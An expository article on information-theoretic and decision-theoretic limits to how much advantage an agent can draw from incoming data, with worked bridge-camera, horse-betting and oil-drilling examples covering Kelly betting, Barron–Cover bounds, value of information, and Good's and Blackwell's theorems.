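# Limits on turning real-time information into better predictions and decisions

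## What it means to turn incoming data into an advantage

Researchers in information theory, statistics and economics have worked out several limits on what an agent can gain from the data it receives. An agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions in response, such as a person, a company or a computer program. Cameras, satellites, market feeds and phones now supply agents with enormous amounts of data almost without delay. A highly capable agent might be able to use most of this data to predict what happens next and to put its money, time and machines where they do the most good, or most of the data might be useless to any agent, however capable.

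There are two common views on how much room there is to improve on the way people use data. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, argued in the 2008 essay *That Alien Message* that human minds infer far less from their senses than the data would allow. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, expect that people already perform close to the best possible level in many fields, including forecasting world events.

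### One camera frame

Suppose a delivery company has a camera on a bridge. A truck is about to leave the depot and will reach the river in twenty minutes, and a dispatcher has to send it either over the bridge or through a tunnel. A program uses a single frame from the camera to estimate whether the bridge is jammed now, which gives the dispatcher a belief. The dispatcher uses that belief to forecast whether the bridge will be jammed in twenty minutes, then picks a route. The payoff is the time the truck saves.

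The advantage can be lost at any step. An uncompressed high-definition color frame takes up about 50 million bits, and nearly all of them describe clouds, road surface and paintwork. In fog, the program may take longer to count the cars than the dispatcher can wait. The jam may depend on a breakdown that has not happened yet, which no amount of analysis of the frame would reveal. The tunnel may be shut, so that the dispatcher would send the truck the same way with a perfect forecast as with none. Other drivers may also have looked at the same camera and already filled the tunnel.

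### Bits, entropy and mutual information

Comparing these losses requires a unit. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, measured information by the uncertainty it removes. One bit is the information gained by learning the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. If the bridge is jammed on half of all afternoons, learning whether it is jammed today provides one bit. If it is jammed on one afternoon in ten, learning this provides less than one bit on average, because the answer is usually the expected one.

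Entropy is the average uncertainty about an outcome, in bits. For two outcomes with probabilities p and 1 − p it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This comes to 1 bit at p = 0.5, about 0.47 at p = 0.1, and zero when the outcome is certain. Shannon deliberately left meaning out of the measure. A frame of random static has more entropy than a picture of the bridge but is useless to the dispatcher.

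The usefulness of data depends on a second quantity, mutual information, which is the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is written I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Shannon's own example is a line that carries 1,000 random zeros and ones per second and flips one in a hundred of them. The line transmits 919 bits of information per second, not 990, because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong, and that uncertainty reduces the information received by 0.081 bits per symbol. If the noise is so heavy that the output bears no relation to the input, half the symbols still match by chance, as they would if the receiver tossed a coin, but the line transmits no information.

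A hit rate can overstate how much information a source provides. If jams and clear roads are equally common and both kinds of error are equally likely, a program that labels the bridge correctly nine times in ten supplies 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, not 0.9.

### The data-processing inequality

The dispatcher needs to know the state of the bridge in twenty minutes, on arrival, which adds a link to the chain. Suppose that the bridge's current state matches its state at arrival nine times in ten, that the program's label matches the current state nine times in ten, and that the two kinds of mismatch are independent. The label then matches the state at arrival when neither mismatch occurs or when both do, which is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai, 2020) gives a formula for such a chain, by which the label carries 1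 − H(0.18) = 0.32 bits about the state at arrival, compared with 0.53 bits for each link alone.

The data-processing inequality is the general rule behind this. If U depends on Y only through X, then I(U;Y) cannot exceed I(X;Y). Yao Xie summarizes the rule in lecture slides for a Duke University course: "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference." The condition on U no longer holds if the program also reads a notice about roadworks, because the notice is a second observation. The limit then applies to the frame and the notice together.

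According to *Information, Processes and Games* (2016), much of the usefulness of computation lies in discarding irrelevant information and keeping what is needed. A choice between two routes can depend on at most one bit, so 50 million binary digits must be reduced to one before the truck can leave. People reduce information on a similar scale. An estimate in *Discrete scaling and criticality in a chain of adaptive excitable integrators* (2022) puts the flow from the human senses at about ten million bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes a survey in which Zheng and Meister found that people select outcomes at only about ten bits per second in typing, movement and memory tasks. This million-to-one ratio is a poor measure of waste, since a typist may have to take in much of a page to choose the next key.

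### How much of a stream bears on its future

A better estimate of the waste would compare all the information in a data stream with the part that helps prediction. In *Predictability, complexity and learning*, Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby define predictive information as the mutual information between a data stream's past and its future. They single it out because acting takes time, so data can guide an action only to the extent that they are relevant to the world when the action happens.

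The calculation is short. Let S(T) be the entropy of a stretch of data of length T. The information that a past of length T gives about a future of length T′ is

I(T, T′) = S(T) + S(T′) − S(T + T′)

When T is large, S(T) is the sum of a steady part S₀T, where S₀ is the rate at which new surprise arrives, and a remainder S₁(T) that grows more slowly than T. The steady parts cancel, so a past of length T contributes only S₁(T) to predicting an entire endless future.

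A thousand tosses of a coin known to be fair have 1,000 bits of entropy but no predictive information. If the coin has an unknown bias, past tosses help with prediction because they narrow down the bias, but each doubling of the record adds only about half a bit of predictive information. Going from a thousand tosses to a million usually adds hundreds of thousands of bits of entropy but only about five bits of predictive information.

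Bialek and colleagues simulated three chains of a billion magnetic spins, each pointing up or down, to show how the remainder can differ. In the first chain, the strength of the pull between neighbors was fixed, and the remainder stayed constant because only the last spin helps to predict the next one. In the second, they redrew the strength at random every 400,000 spins, and the remainder grew with the logarithm of the length because a longer record gave a more precise estimate of the current strength. The third chain had many random pulls acting over long distances. Its remainder grew faster still, as a power of the length, because there was always some weaker influence left to learn.

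In all three, the remainder becomes an ever smaller fraction of the total. *Complexity Through Nonextensivity* concludes that a vanishing fraction of what an observer takes in is relevant to prediction. This is probably the strongest general argument that most data are of no use to anyone. It assumes that the statistics of the stream do not change over time and that new surprises keep arriving. (In a fully deterministic stream, S₀ is zero and the fraction need not shrink.) The argument also concerns only the share of the data that is relevant. The amount can grow without limit while the share falls toward zero, as in the second and third chains, and even a small amount, such as five bits, may be worth a lot to someone who can bet on the coin.

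### Limited computation

Everything so far assumes an observer with unlimited computation. Real agents are bounded observers, whose computation is limited, so a signal can contain information they cannot extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) begins with the example of intercepted messages in code. By Shannon's measure, the messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans because an observer with unlimited computation could break the code, but an analyst who cannot break it learns almost nothing about those plans.

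Their remedy is to specify which prediction methods the observer can run. The usable information in X about Y is then how much seeing X improves the best forecast of Y that those methods can produce. If the set includes every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information. If it includes only methods for reading plain text, decoding a message raises the usable information from about zero to a substantial amount. Processing can therefore create usable information. The data-processing inequality still holds for an observer who can use any method.

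Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, extend this idea by dividing data into the structure that a bounded observer can learn, called epiplexity, and the part that stays unpredictable given the observer's limited computing power. The same data can fall into either part, depending on the observer. A pseudorandom generator, for example, is a short program that stretches a secret starting number into a long string of digits. Anyone with the number can reproduce every digit, but if cryptographers are right about the best generators, nobody without it can feasibly predict the next digit appreciably better than by guessing. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* contrasts this with the game-playing program AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play with no human games, only the rules and a great deal of computation. By the classical measures it learned almost nothing, since the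 rules already determine the best moves.

More computing power would therefore make it possible to use some of the data that look useless today, such as the foggy frame, but it would not help with a frame that lacks the relevant fact.

### Scoring forecasts

Measuring how much an agent has extracted from its data requires grading its forecasts. A common grade for probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose the dispatcher gives a jam an 80% chance on Monday, 30% on Tuesday and 60% on Wednesday, and only Monday has a jam. The squared gaps are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, which average to a score of 0.163. Forecasting 50% every day would have scored 0.25.

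The score rewards honesty about uncertainty. A dispatcher who relies on the program's label, which agrees with the state at arrival 82% of the time, does best by forecasting 82% or 18%, for an average score of 0.148. Treating the label as certain gives 0.18. The whole bridge example then looks like this:

| What the dispatcher knows | Correct calls | Bits about the bridge at arrival | Best average Brier score |
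|---|---|---|---|
| Only that jams occur half the time | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| The program's label | 82% | 0.32 | 0.148 |
| The true state of the bridge now | 90% | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| The state at arrival | 100% | 1 | 0 |

Even a flawless program could only move the dispatcher from the second row to the third. The remaining 0.09 is irreducible error, the forecasting error that remains however well the available information is used. More information, such as footage from a second camera a mile up the road, could lower that figure. Narayanan and Kapoor use the term more strictly, for error that comes from randomness in what is being predicted, which no camera would remove.

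An outside observer can't easily tell how much of a forecaster's error is irreducible in either sense. A score of 0.148 could come from poor software or unpredictable traffic. The table separates the two only because its probabilities were made up. Nobody has such a table for elections or share prices, so researchers have to find the limit on accuracy indirectly, for instance by deriving it from theory or by checking whether better methods and more data still improve the score.

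### Absolute limits and relative advantage

A ceiling on accuracy limits how well an agent can predict, but it does not determine how much the agent can gain over its rivals. That gain can be large when the ceiling is low or small when it is high.

Suppose a competing firm also sends a truck to the river every day and relies on the 82% label, while the first company has bought a flawless program and gets 90%, the highest accuracy the frame allows. On most days both firms choose the same route and neither gains on the other. They choose differently only when the competitor's label is wrong about the present state of the bridge, which happens one day in ten. The first company makes the better choice on nine out of ten of those days, so if the customer pays whichever truck arrives first, it wins nine times as often as its competitor when they disagree, even though it is only eight percentage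 points more accurate overall.

If the competitor buys the same program, both firms will forecast as well as is possible within the frame, and the competitor will forecast better than it did before. But both will also send their trucks the same way every day, so the first company will lose its lead.

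## What a tip is worth to a gambler

Gambling on a private tip is one of the few activities in which bits convert exactly into money. Kelly worked out the conversion in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). Shannon had proved that a noisy line can carry messages with almost no errors at a rate equal to its mutual information if the sender uses a suitable code. Engineers were also using mutual information to judge equipment such as radar, where nobody encodes anything, and Kelly objected that they had no grounds for this. To find out what the quantity means without a code, he imagined a gambler who hears the results of games over an unreliable private wire while the betting is still open.

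### How much to bet

Suppose two equally good horses race each other repeatedly, and a bookmaker pays even money, so a winning $1 bet returns $2 and a losing bet returns nothing. Before each race, a tipster names a horse and is right with probability q, independently of the other races. The gambler can bet any share of their wealth. Nobody else has the tip, so the odds do not move.

If the tipster is never wrong, the gambler should bet everything and will double their wealth in every race. Kelly compared one such tip per week to an investment that pays 100% interest per week.

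Even if the tipster is sometimes wrong, betting everything gives the highest expected wealth. At q = 0.6, a dollar bet returns $1.20 on average, so after 34 races the expected wealth is 1.2³⁴, or almost 500 times the starting sum. But that average comes entirely from the roughly one-in-35-million chance that the tipster is right in all 34 races, and otherwise the gambler ends up broke.

Kelly's gambler instead bets a fixed fraction f of current wealth on the tipped horse. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After W wins and L losses, a starting sum V₀ has become

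V = V₀ (1 + f)^W (1 − f)^L

The base-2 logarithm of V/V₀ is the number of times wealth has doubled. Over many races the share of wins settles at q, so the growth rate, in doublings per race, is

G(f) = q log₂(1 + f) + (1 − q) log₂(1 − f)

This is highest where its slope is zero, which happens when q/(1 + f) = (1 − q)/(1 − f), or f = 2q − 1. At that stake 1 + f equals 2q and 1 − f equals 2(1 − q). Substituting these gives

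G = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) = 1 − H(q)

The gambler's uncertainty about the winner is one bit before the tip and H(q) bits after it, so the mutual information between the tip and the winner is 1 − H(q) bits. Without a tip, the best growth rate at these odds is zero, so the tip raises the best growth rate by exactly this number of doublings per race.

| How often the tip is right | Best share of wealth to bet | Doublings per race | Races needed to double |
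|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0 | never |
| 55% | 10% | 0.007 | 138 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.029 | 34 |
| 75% | 50% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |

Weak tips are worth little. When a tip's accuracy is close to 50%, the growth rate rises roughly with the square of the edge, so a 60% tip is worth four times as much as a 55% tip. A 90% tip is worth 18 times as much as a 60% tip.

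### Why count doublings?

Kelly used a logarithm because gains multiply from race to race, so their logarithms add up, and the law of large numbers applies to sums. Economists often use one for a different reason, to express the idea that an extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. If two gamblers bet different fixed fractions on the same endless series of tips, the one who bets 2q − 1 will, with probability one, eventually get ahead and stay ahead. Kelly proved this only for rivals who also bet in a fixed way. Breiman later proved that Kelly's strategy also outgrows other strategies in the long run.

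Kelly betting also carries a guarantee over shorter series of races. Hirono and Hidaka (2015), in *Jarzynski-type equalities in gambling*, derive an equation that Bell and Cover had found earlier for stock investing: the ratio of any rival's wealth to the Kelly gambler's has an expected value of exactly 1, however the rival bets. A rival therefore has at most a one in ten chance of having ten times as much as the Kelly gambler after any given number of races.

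It can take many races, though, for a gambler to be reasonably sure of a gain. A gambler with a 60% tip has an average growth of 0.029 doublings per race, with a standard deviation of 0.29 by Hirono and Hidaka's formula for the variance. After 34 races, wealth should on average have doubled once, but the gambler still has about a one in four chance of being below the starting sum. The average total growth reaches twice its standard deviation after about 390 races with a 60% tip, compared with 13 races with a 90% tip.

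Many gamblers therefore bet only part of what Kelly recommends. With the 60% tip, betting 10% of wealth instead of 20% cuts the swings in half but keeps three quarters of the growth.

The conversion from bits to doublings also depends on reinvestment. Kelly gave the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar each week but not reinvest his winnings. This gambler should bet the whole dollar on whatever has the highest expected return. A 60% tip is then worth 20 cents a week and a 90% tip 80 cents, which is four times as much rather than 18 times. Mutual information measures a tip's value only if the gambler can reinvest winnings and choose the size of each bet.

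### Odds and the bookmaker's cut

Kelly found that a gambler who faces a bookmaker with no profit margin should divide all their wealth among the horses in proportion to each one's chance of winning, given the tip. This rule works for any number of horses, and the split is the same whatever the posted odds, even money or not. Betting on every horse has the same effect as keeping some money back, because bets on opposite outcomes partly cancel.

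Suppose the two horses are still equally good, but the bookmaker wrongly pays three dollars for each dollar bet on the gray and $1.50 for each dollar bet on the brown. A gambler with no tip puts half their wealth on each and gains 0.085 doublings per race from the bookmaker's mistake. A gambler with the 60% tip puts 60% on the tipped horse and 40% on the other, and gains 0.114. The tip adds 0.029, the same as at even money. Kelly proved that a given tip adds the same amount at any odds without a margin, however badly they are set.

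This rule fails when the bookmaker takes a margin, because bets that would otherwise cancel each other out now lose money. If the bookmaker keeps 10% and pays $1.80 for each winning dollar, a gambler with the 60% tip should bet only 10% of their wealth, and will gain 0.006 doublings per race. Their wealth then takes about 170 races to double instead of 34. If the bookmaker keeps a sixth or more, the gambler should not bet at all, so the 0.029 bits the tip supplies are worth nothing to them.

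### The cost of wrong beliefs

So far the gambler has known exactly how good the tip is. Suppose they believe it is right with probability b when the true figure is q. They will bet 2b − 1 of their wealth, and their growth rate will fall short of the best possible by

D(q‖b) = q log₂(q/b) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − b))

This quantity is the relative entropy between the truth and the belief. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise.

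Overconfidence in a tip can cost a gambler more than the tip is worth. A tip that is right 60% of the time is worth 0.029 doublings of wealth per race to a gambler who knows its accuracy. A gambler who believes it is right 70% of the time loses 0.033 doublings per race compared with one who knows the truth, and would do better to ignore the tip. If they believe it is right 90% of the time, they lose 0.45 by the same comparison, and their wealth halves about every 2.4 races. A gambler who underestimates the tip's accuracy as 55% loses only 0.007.

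*A Mathematical Theory of Value* (Qian, 2026) combines both parts in one formula. For any odds without a margin, a gambler's growth rate is the relative entropy between the truth and the odds, minus the relative entropy between the truth and the gambler's beliefs. The gambler makes money only if their beliefs are closer to the truth than the odds are.

Qian also tested this on small language models. Ten models answered questions from three benchmarks, and Qian treated each answer as a tip about the correct one. Qian used some of the questions to measure how reliable each model's answers were, then placed imaginary bets on the rest. Growth rose by 0.935 for each additional unit of mutual information between the models' answers and the correct ones. Growth and mutual information are equal by definition on the questions used to measure reliability, so the test mainly shows that reliability measured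 on some questions carries over to others. A smaller experiment showed the effect of overconfidence, using one model that chose correctly 79% of the time. Bets that allowed for its real error rate gained 1.3 doublings per question, while overconfident bets on the same answers lost 4.7.

### Stock markets

A losing bet on a horse takes the whole stake, but a poor investment usually leaves something behind. Barron and Cover (1988), in *A Bound on the Financial Value of Information*, asked what happens to Kelly's result in a general market. Their investor divides wealth among several stocks in each period without borrowing or betting on prices to fall, and chooses the division with the highest growth rate. They proved that side information Y about the stocks' returns X raises this growth rate by some amount Δ, where

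0 ≤ Δ ≤ I(X;Y)

Each bit can therefore at most double the investor's wealth.

The proof first shows that in any such market, an investor with a wrong belief about the returns loses at most the relative entropy between the truth and that belief. An investor who does not see Y has a belief that is correct on average but wrong for the particular value that Y has taken. The relative entropy between the truth and this belief, averaged over all the values of Y, is the mutual information.

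A horse race reaches this upper limit, but other markets can fall well short of it. Suppose an investor can hold cash or a stock that either doubles or halves in each period, with equal chances. Without information, the best policy is to keep half in each, which grows wealth by an average of 0.085 doublings per period. With a perfect one-bit tip each period, the investor holds the stock before every rise and cash before every fall, which raises average growth to 0.5 doublings. The bit adds 0.415 doublings, less than half of what it would add at the racetrack, because the uninformed investor was already making money and lost only part of their stake when the stock fell.

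Barron and Cover give an example in which a bit is worth nothing. One stock always keeps its value, while another falls to either half or three quarters of its value. A tip revealing how far it will fall supplies one bit, but nobody should hold the falling stock in either case, so the tip does not change the investment.

Tepedelenlioglu (2021), in *Portfolio Growth Rate and Ergodic Capacity of Fading Channels*, found another limit that covers this case. The most useful thing an investor could learn is which stock will do best in the coming period, so no side information can add more doublings than the entropy of that fact. In Barron and Cover's example, the same stock always does best, so the entropy is zero and any tip is worth nothing. This limit is particularly useful when the data are detailed. A forecast of the closing prices of 500 stocks to the last cent could contain thousands of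 bits, but it could add at most log₂ 500, or about nine, doublings per period.

### Tips that arrive over time

Tips usually arrive one after another, and a gambler can use only the ones that have already arrived. This makes ordinary mutual information a misleading measure of their value. Suppose the tipster names the winner of the previous race. If the races are independent, these tips are useless. But the full list of tips and the full list of winners would still have almost one bit of mutual information per race, because each tip matches the winner one place earlier in the list.

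Permuter, Kim and Weissman (2009), in *Interpretations of Directed Information in Portfolio Theory, Data Compression, and Hypothesis Testing*, solve this problem with a quantity that Massey had introduced to study communication with feedback. The directed information from tips Y to winners X over n races is

I(Yⁿ → Xⁿ) = Σ I(Y₁, …, Yᵢ ; Xᵢ | X₁, …, Xᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the races i = 1 to n. Each term is the number of bits that the tips received so far supply about race i, beyond what the earlier winners already reveal. For the tipster who repeats old results, every term is zero. The full bit of mutual information runs in the other direction, from past winners to later tips, and nobody can bet on a race that is over.

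Permuter and colleagues proved that the total gain from the tips equals the directed information in horse races and is at most the directed information in stock markets. If the races are independent and each tip concerns only its own race, the horse-race result reduces to Kelly's.

Permuter and colleagues give an example with two horses, in which the last winner tends to win again. Suppose it does so nine times in ten, and the tip is also right nine times in ten. At even money, a gambler who knows only the last winner gains 0.53 doublings per race. The tip would be worth the same on its own. But a gambler who knows the last winner can already predict the tip 82% of the time, so by the paper's formula the tip adds only H(0.18) − H(0.1) = 0.21 doublings per race.

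Tips are worth more when they arrive earlier. If the gambler also has the tip for the following race, the gain rises from 0.21 to 0.28, because a horse likely to win the next race is likely to win this one too. The gain reaches the full mutual information between tips and winners only if the gambler already has every future tip.

### Learning a coin's bias from its past

A gambler without a tipster can still learn from past outcomes. Suppose the gambler now bets at even money on flips of a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. If every bias was equally likely at the start, then after h heads in n flips the chance of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2). The chance of heads on the first flip is one half, so the gambler stakes nothing. If it lands heads, the chance of another head is two thirds, and the gambler bets a third of their wealth on it.

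Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time. Someone who knows this gains an average of 0.029 doublings of wealth per flip. The learner bets on partly wrong beliefs and falls behind by a total of about two doublings after 70 flips, four after a thousand and nine after a million. The two doublings lost over the first 70 flips cancel everything the learner could expect to gain from the bias in that time, but the nine lost over a million flips are small compared with the roughly 29,000 gained by the person who knew the bias. Barron and Cover proved more generally that, in markets where each period is independent of the others, an investor whose estimates of the market improve fast enough will reach the same long-run growth rate as one who knew the odds all along.

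These nine doublings measure how much there was to learn. For a coin with an unknown bias, the past bears on the future only through the bias, so the predictive information in a record of N flips equals the number of bits it supplies about the bias. This is

½ log₂ N + a constant

The factor of ½ arises because the gambler knows the bias to within roughly 1/√N after N flips. The record therefore distinguishes about √N possible biases, and the base-2 logarithm of √N is ½ log₂ N. For a million flips this term is about 10 bits. If all biases were equally likely at first, the constant is about −0.6, so the total is about 9.4 bits.

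The record of a million flips contains far more information, at most a million bits and about 721,000 on average if all biases are equally likely. Nearly all of this is the order in which heads and tails fell, which has no bearing on the next flip. The gambler can keep only the number of heads, which takes 20 bits to write down, and even that is more precise than necessary.

Kelly's theorem converts these 9.4 bits into winnings. Suppose a gambler who is about to start betting on the coin could buy the record of its past million flips. The record would let them bet well from the first flip instead of learning the bias as they went along, though they would eventually bet just as well without it. Over the entire future, the record would be worth an average of 9.4 extra doublings of their money, or a factor of roughly 650. This is a lot of money but a tiny fraction of what a million bits of inside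 information about future flips would bring.

### Predictive information in general

As a record grows, the share of it that helps predict the future shrinks toward zero, as it does for the coin. Bialek and colleagues proved in 2001 that this holds for any stream whose statistics stay the same and which keeps producing surprises.

The result is very general but rather weak, since it doesn't specify how fast predictive information grows. Bialek and colleagues work out the answer for several kinds of stream. A signal that repeats every 60 seconds, sampled once per second, contains at most log₂ 60, or about six, bits about its future, because an observer who knows the current point in the cycle knows everything that follows. If each step in a stream depends only on the previous one, the stream contains at most log₂ of its number of possible states. If a fixed rule with K unknown numbers generates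 the data, predictive information after N observations grows as (K/2) log₂ N. A model with a hundred unknown numbers could therefore extract about a thousand bits from a million observations, compared with ten for the coin.

The same calculation gives the rate of learning. After N observations, ignorance of the rule adds about 0.72 K/N bits of avoidable surprise to the next observation. For the coin, this is 0.0007 bits after a thousand flips. Bialek and colleagues call this decline a law of diminishing returns.

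The returns diminish in this way only if the rule stays the same. Suppose someone replaces the coin every thousand flips with another of unknown bias, and the gambler can see when this happens. Each replacement makes the old record useless, and the gambler has to learn roughly another 4.4 bits. Fresh data is then worth having indefinitely, although still less than one percent of it is useful.

### The energy cost of useless memory

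Physicists have found that keeping information that does not help with prediction uses at least a minimum amount of energy. *The thermodynamics of prediction* (Still, Sivak and colleagues, 2012) studies a system in surroundings at a fixed temperature, such as a molecule in a cell, that responds to a randomly changing signal. Because the system responds, its state at any moment contains some information about the signal. Some of this information is about what the signal will do next, and the paper calls the rest nostalgia.

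They divide time into steps. First the signal changes while the system stays as it was, which does work on the system. Then the system adjusts to the new signal and exchanges heat with its surroundings. Let I_mem be the mutual information between the system's state and the current signal, and I_pred the mutual information between that same state and the next signal. The average work lost for good while the signal changes is

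W_lost = kT ln 2 × (I_mem − I_pred)

where T is the temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, and the information is in bits.

Suppose a molecular switch copies a signal that is either on or off. If the signal is a fair coin flip at every step, the copy holds one bit about the present and none about the next step, so the switch wastes at least kT ln 2 per step. If the signal stays the same nine times in ten, the copy holds 0.53 bits about the next step, and the minimum waste falls to 0.47 kT ln 2. The switch usually loses more energy while it adjusts, so over a series of steps the formula gives only a lower bound on the waste.

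Real losses come closer to the bound in some systems than in others. In a model with two states, *Energy dissipation and information flow in coupled Markovian systems* (2018) reports that nostalgia accounts for nearly all the lost energy when the system adjusts quickly and the signal affects it strongly, but for a smaller share when the signal affects it only weakly. *The fundamental thermodynamic bounds on finite models* (2019) derives a related bound for devices that generate a pattern. The extra energy these devices need depends on how much information they store, and later erase, about the pattern's past that is unrelated to its future.

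Still and colleagues also use their result to refine Landauer's principle, which holds that erasing a bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat. For a system that follows a changing signal, they add the nostalgia to this minimum. Their derivation assumes that the system starts in equilibrium, that its next state depends only on its present state and the current signal, and that it does not affect the signal.

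These amounts of energy are far too small to matter to a gambler. At room temperature, kT ln 2 is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a computer that wasted one bit in each of a billion steps per second would lose three trillionths of a watt in this way. The loss is more significant for a molecular machine such as kinesin, a motor protein that carries cargo inside cells, because each fuel molecule it uses releases only about thirty times kT ln 2.

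## When a test is worth nothing to an oil company

Kelly's gambler could profit from any informative tip because he could match the size of his bet to the tip's strength. Most decisions can't be adjusted so finely. An oil company either drills a well or doesn't, and a test that doesn't change that choice earns it nothing, however many bits of information the test provides.

The value of information is the expected gain from seeing it before making a decision. Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, developed the idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966). Howard objected that Shannon's measure of information depends only on probabilities, so it cannot show how much an uncertainty matters to someone who has to act.

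### One well and two tests

Suppose a site has a 40% chance of containing oil. Drilling makes a net gain of $200 million if there is oil and loses $70 million if the site is dry, and leaving the site alone makes nothing. The company wants the highest average payoff. In millions of dollars, drilling without a test is worth

0.4 × 200 − 0.6 × 70 = 80 − 42 = 38

so the company drills.

Howard found the most any test could be worth by imagining a clairvoyant who always knows whether there is oil. A company with the clairvoyant's help would drill only when there was oil, for an average payoff of 0.4 × 200 = 80. Perfect knowledge is worth 80 − 38 = 42, the average loss it would avoid on dry wells. No test can be worth more than this, because a company with perfect knowledge already makes the best choice every time.

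Now suppose the company can run a test that is right 80% of the time, both at sites with oil and at dry ones. The table shows how often each combination of site type and test result occurs, and how much drilling after each result contributes to the average payoff.

| Result of the 80% test | Oil present | Site dry | Contribution from drilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Oil" | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.32 × 200 − 0.12 × 70 = 55.6 |
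| "Dry" | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.08 × 200 − 0.48 × 70 = −17.6 |

The two contributions, 55.6 and −17.6, add up to 38, which is the value of drilling regardless of the test result. A company that drills only after an "oil" result keeps the 55.6 and avoids the loss of 17.6, so the test is worth 17.6.

A test that is right 60% of the time gives a different picture.

| Result of the 60% test | Oil present | Site dry | Contribution from drilling |
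|---|---|---|---|
| "Oil" | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.24 × 200 − 0.24 × 70 = 31.2 |
| "Dry" | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.16 × 200 − 0.36 × 70 = 6.8 |

A "dry" result now lowers the chance of oil from 40% to 0.16/0.52, or 31%, but drilling is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 70/270, or 26%. The company therefore drills whatever the result and still averages 38, so the test is worth nothing. If the company didn't drill after a "dry" result, it would average only 31.2.

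The test does supply information. It indicates oil 48% of the time, so the mutual information between the result and the presence of oil is H(0.48) − H(0.6) = 0.999 − 0.971, or about 0.03 bits.

More generally, a company that follows a test with accuracy r avoids an average of 42r in losses on dry wells and gives up 80(1 − r) in missed oil. The first amount exceeds the second only if r is above 80/122, or about 66%.

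| How often the test is right | Bits about the oil | Best choice after a "dry" result | Value of the test ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | drill | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 | drill | 0 |
| 70% | 0.11 | leave | 5.4 |
| 80% | 0.27 | leave | 17.6 |
| 90% | 0.51 | leave | 29.8 |
| 100% | 0.97 | leave | 42 |

### Good's theorem on free information

The 60% test did not harm the company, because the company could ignore it. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved more generally that an agent who maximizes expected utility, the average value it places on the possible outcomes, never lowers that average by looking at free information before choosing.

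Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof. Let f(j, k) be the contribution to expected utility from taking action j when the result is k, like the entries in the last column of the tables above. An agent who looks first can choose the best action for each result. An agent who does not look has to choose one action for all of them. Good's theorem follows from the fact that

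Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

For the 80% test, the left side is 55.6 + 0 and the right side is 38. The two sides are equal only when the same action is best after every result, as with the 60% test.

Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Torsell credits similar, earlier answers to the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who published hers in 1931, and to Frank Ramsey, whose unpublished proof Brian Skyrms found in an archive in 1986.

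The theorem has several conditions, which Ahmed and Salow examine in *Don't Look Now*. Getting the information must not cost money, take time or cause missed opportunities. Looking must not affect the events that determine the payoff, so the theorem would not cover a test that might damage the oil reservoir. The agent must maximize expected utility and update its beliefs by the rules of probability. It must also be able to tell exactly which result it has received.

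Ahmed and Salow give an example in which the last condition fails. An unmarked clock has a single hand that points in one of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59, and an observer can judge its position only to within one step. The observer can buy a bet that the number is odd or a bet that it is even. Each costs 60 cents and pays a dollar, so an observer who has not looked should refuse both. If the hand points to 53, looking narrows the options to 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so the observer bets on even and loses. An observer who looks loses in the same way at every position, so it is better not to look.

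This works only if the observer can't tell which three positions are still possible after looking. Otherwise they could work out that the hand must point to the middle one. Ahmed and Salow accept that philosophers disagree about whether perception works like this. The problem matters less for an instrument with a digital display, because the company can treat the displayed number as the result and allow for its error rate.

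A more practical limitation is that the theorem relies on the agent's own beliefs, which can be wrong. If a company thinks a test is right 80% of the time but it is right only 60% of the time, the company will expect to gain 17.6 from following it but will lose 6.8 on average. The theorem also applies only to an agent acting alone, since information can lose value when rivals have it too.

### Blackwell's theorem on comparing sources

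A company choosing between two tests might want to know whether one is better for every possible decision. The statistician David Blackwell showed that one test is at least as valuable as another for every decision and every starting belief if and only if the second is a garbling of the first, meaning that someone could reproduce the second test's results by adding random noise to the first's.

The 60% test is a garbling of the 80% test. If the company reverses each result of the 80% test with probability one third, the altered result is right 0.8 × ⅔ + 0.2 × ⅓ = 60% of the time. A company with the 80% test could therefore imitate one with the 60% test, so it could never do worse.

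The other half of the theorem is harder to prove. If the second source is not a garbling of the first, the second is worth more for at least one decision. *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem* (2017) derives a slightly stronger version, in which the starting beliefs and the available actions stay fixed and only the payoffs vary. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) showed that for questions with two possible answers, such as whether a site has oil, the comparison depends only on the rates of false alarms and misses.

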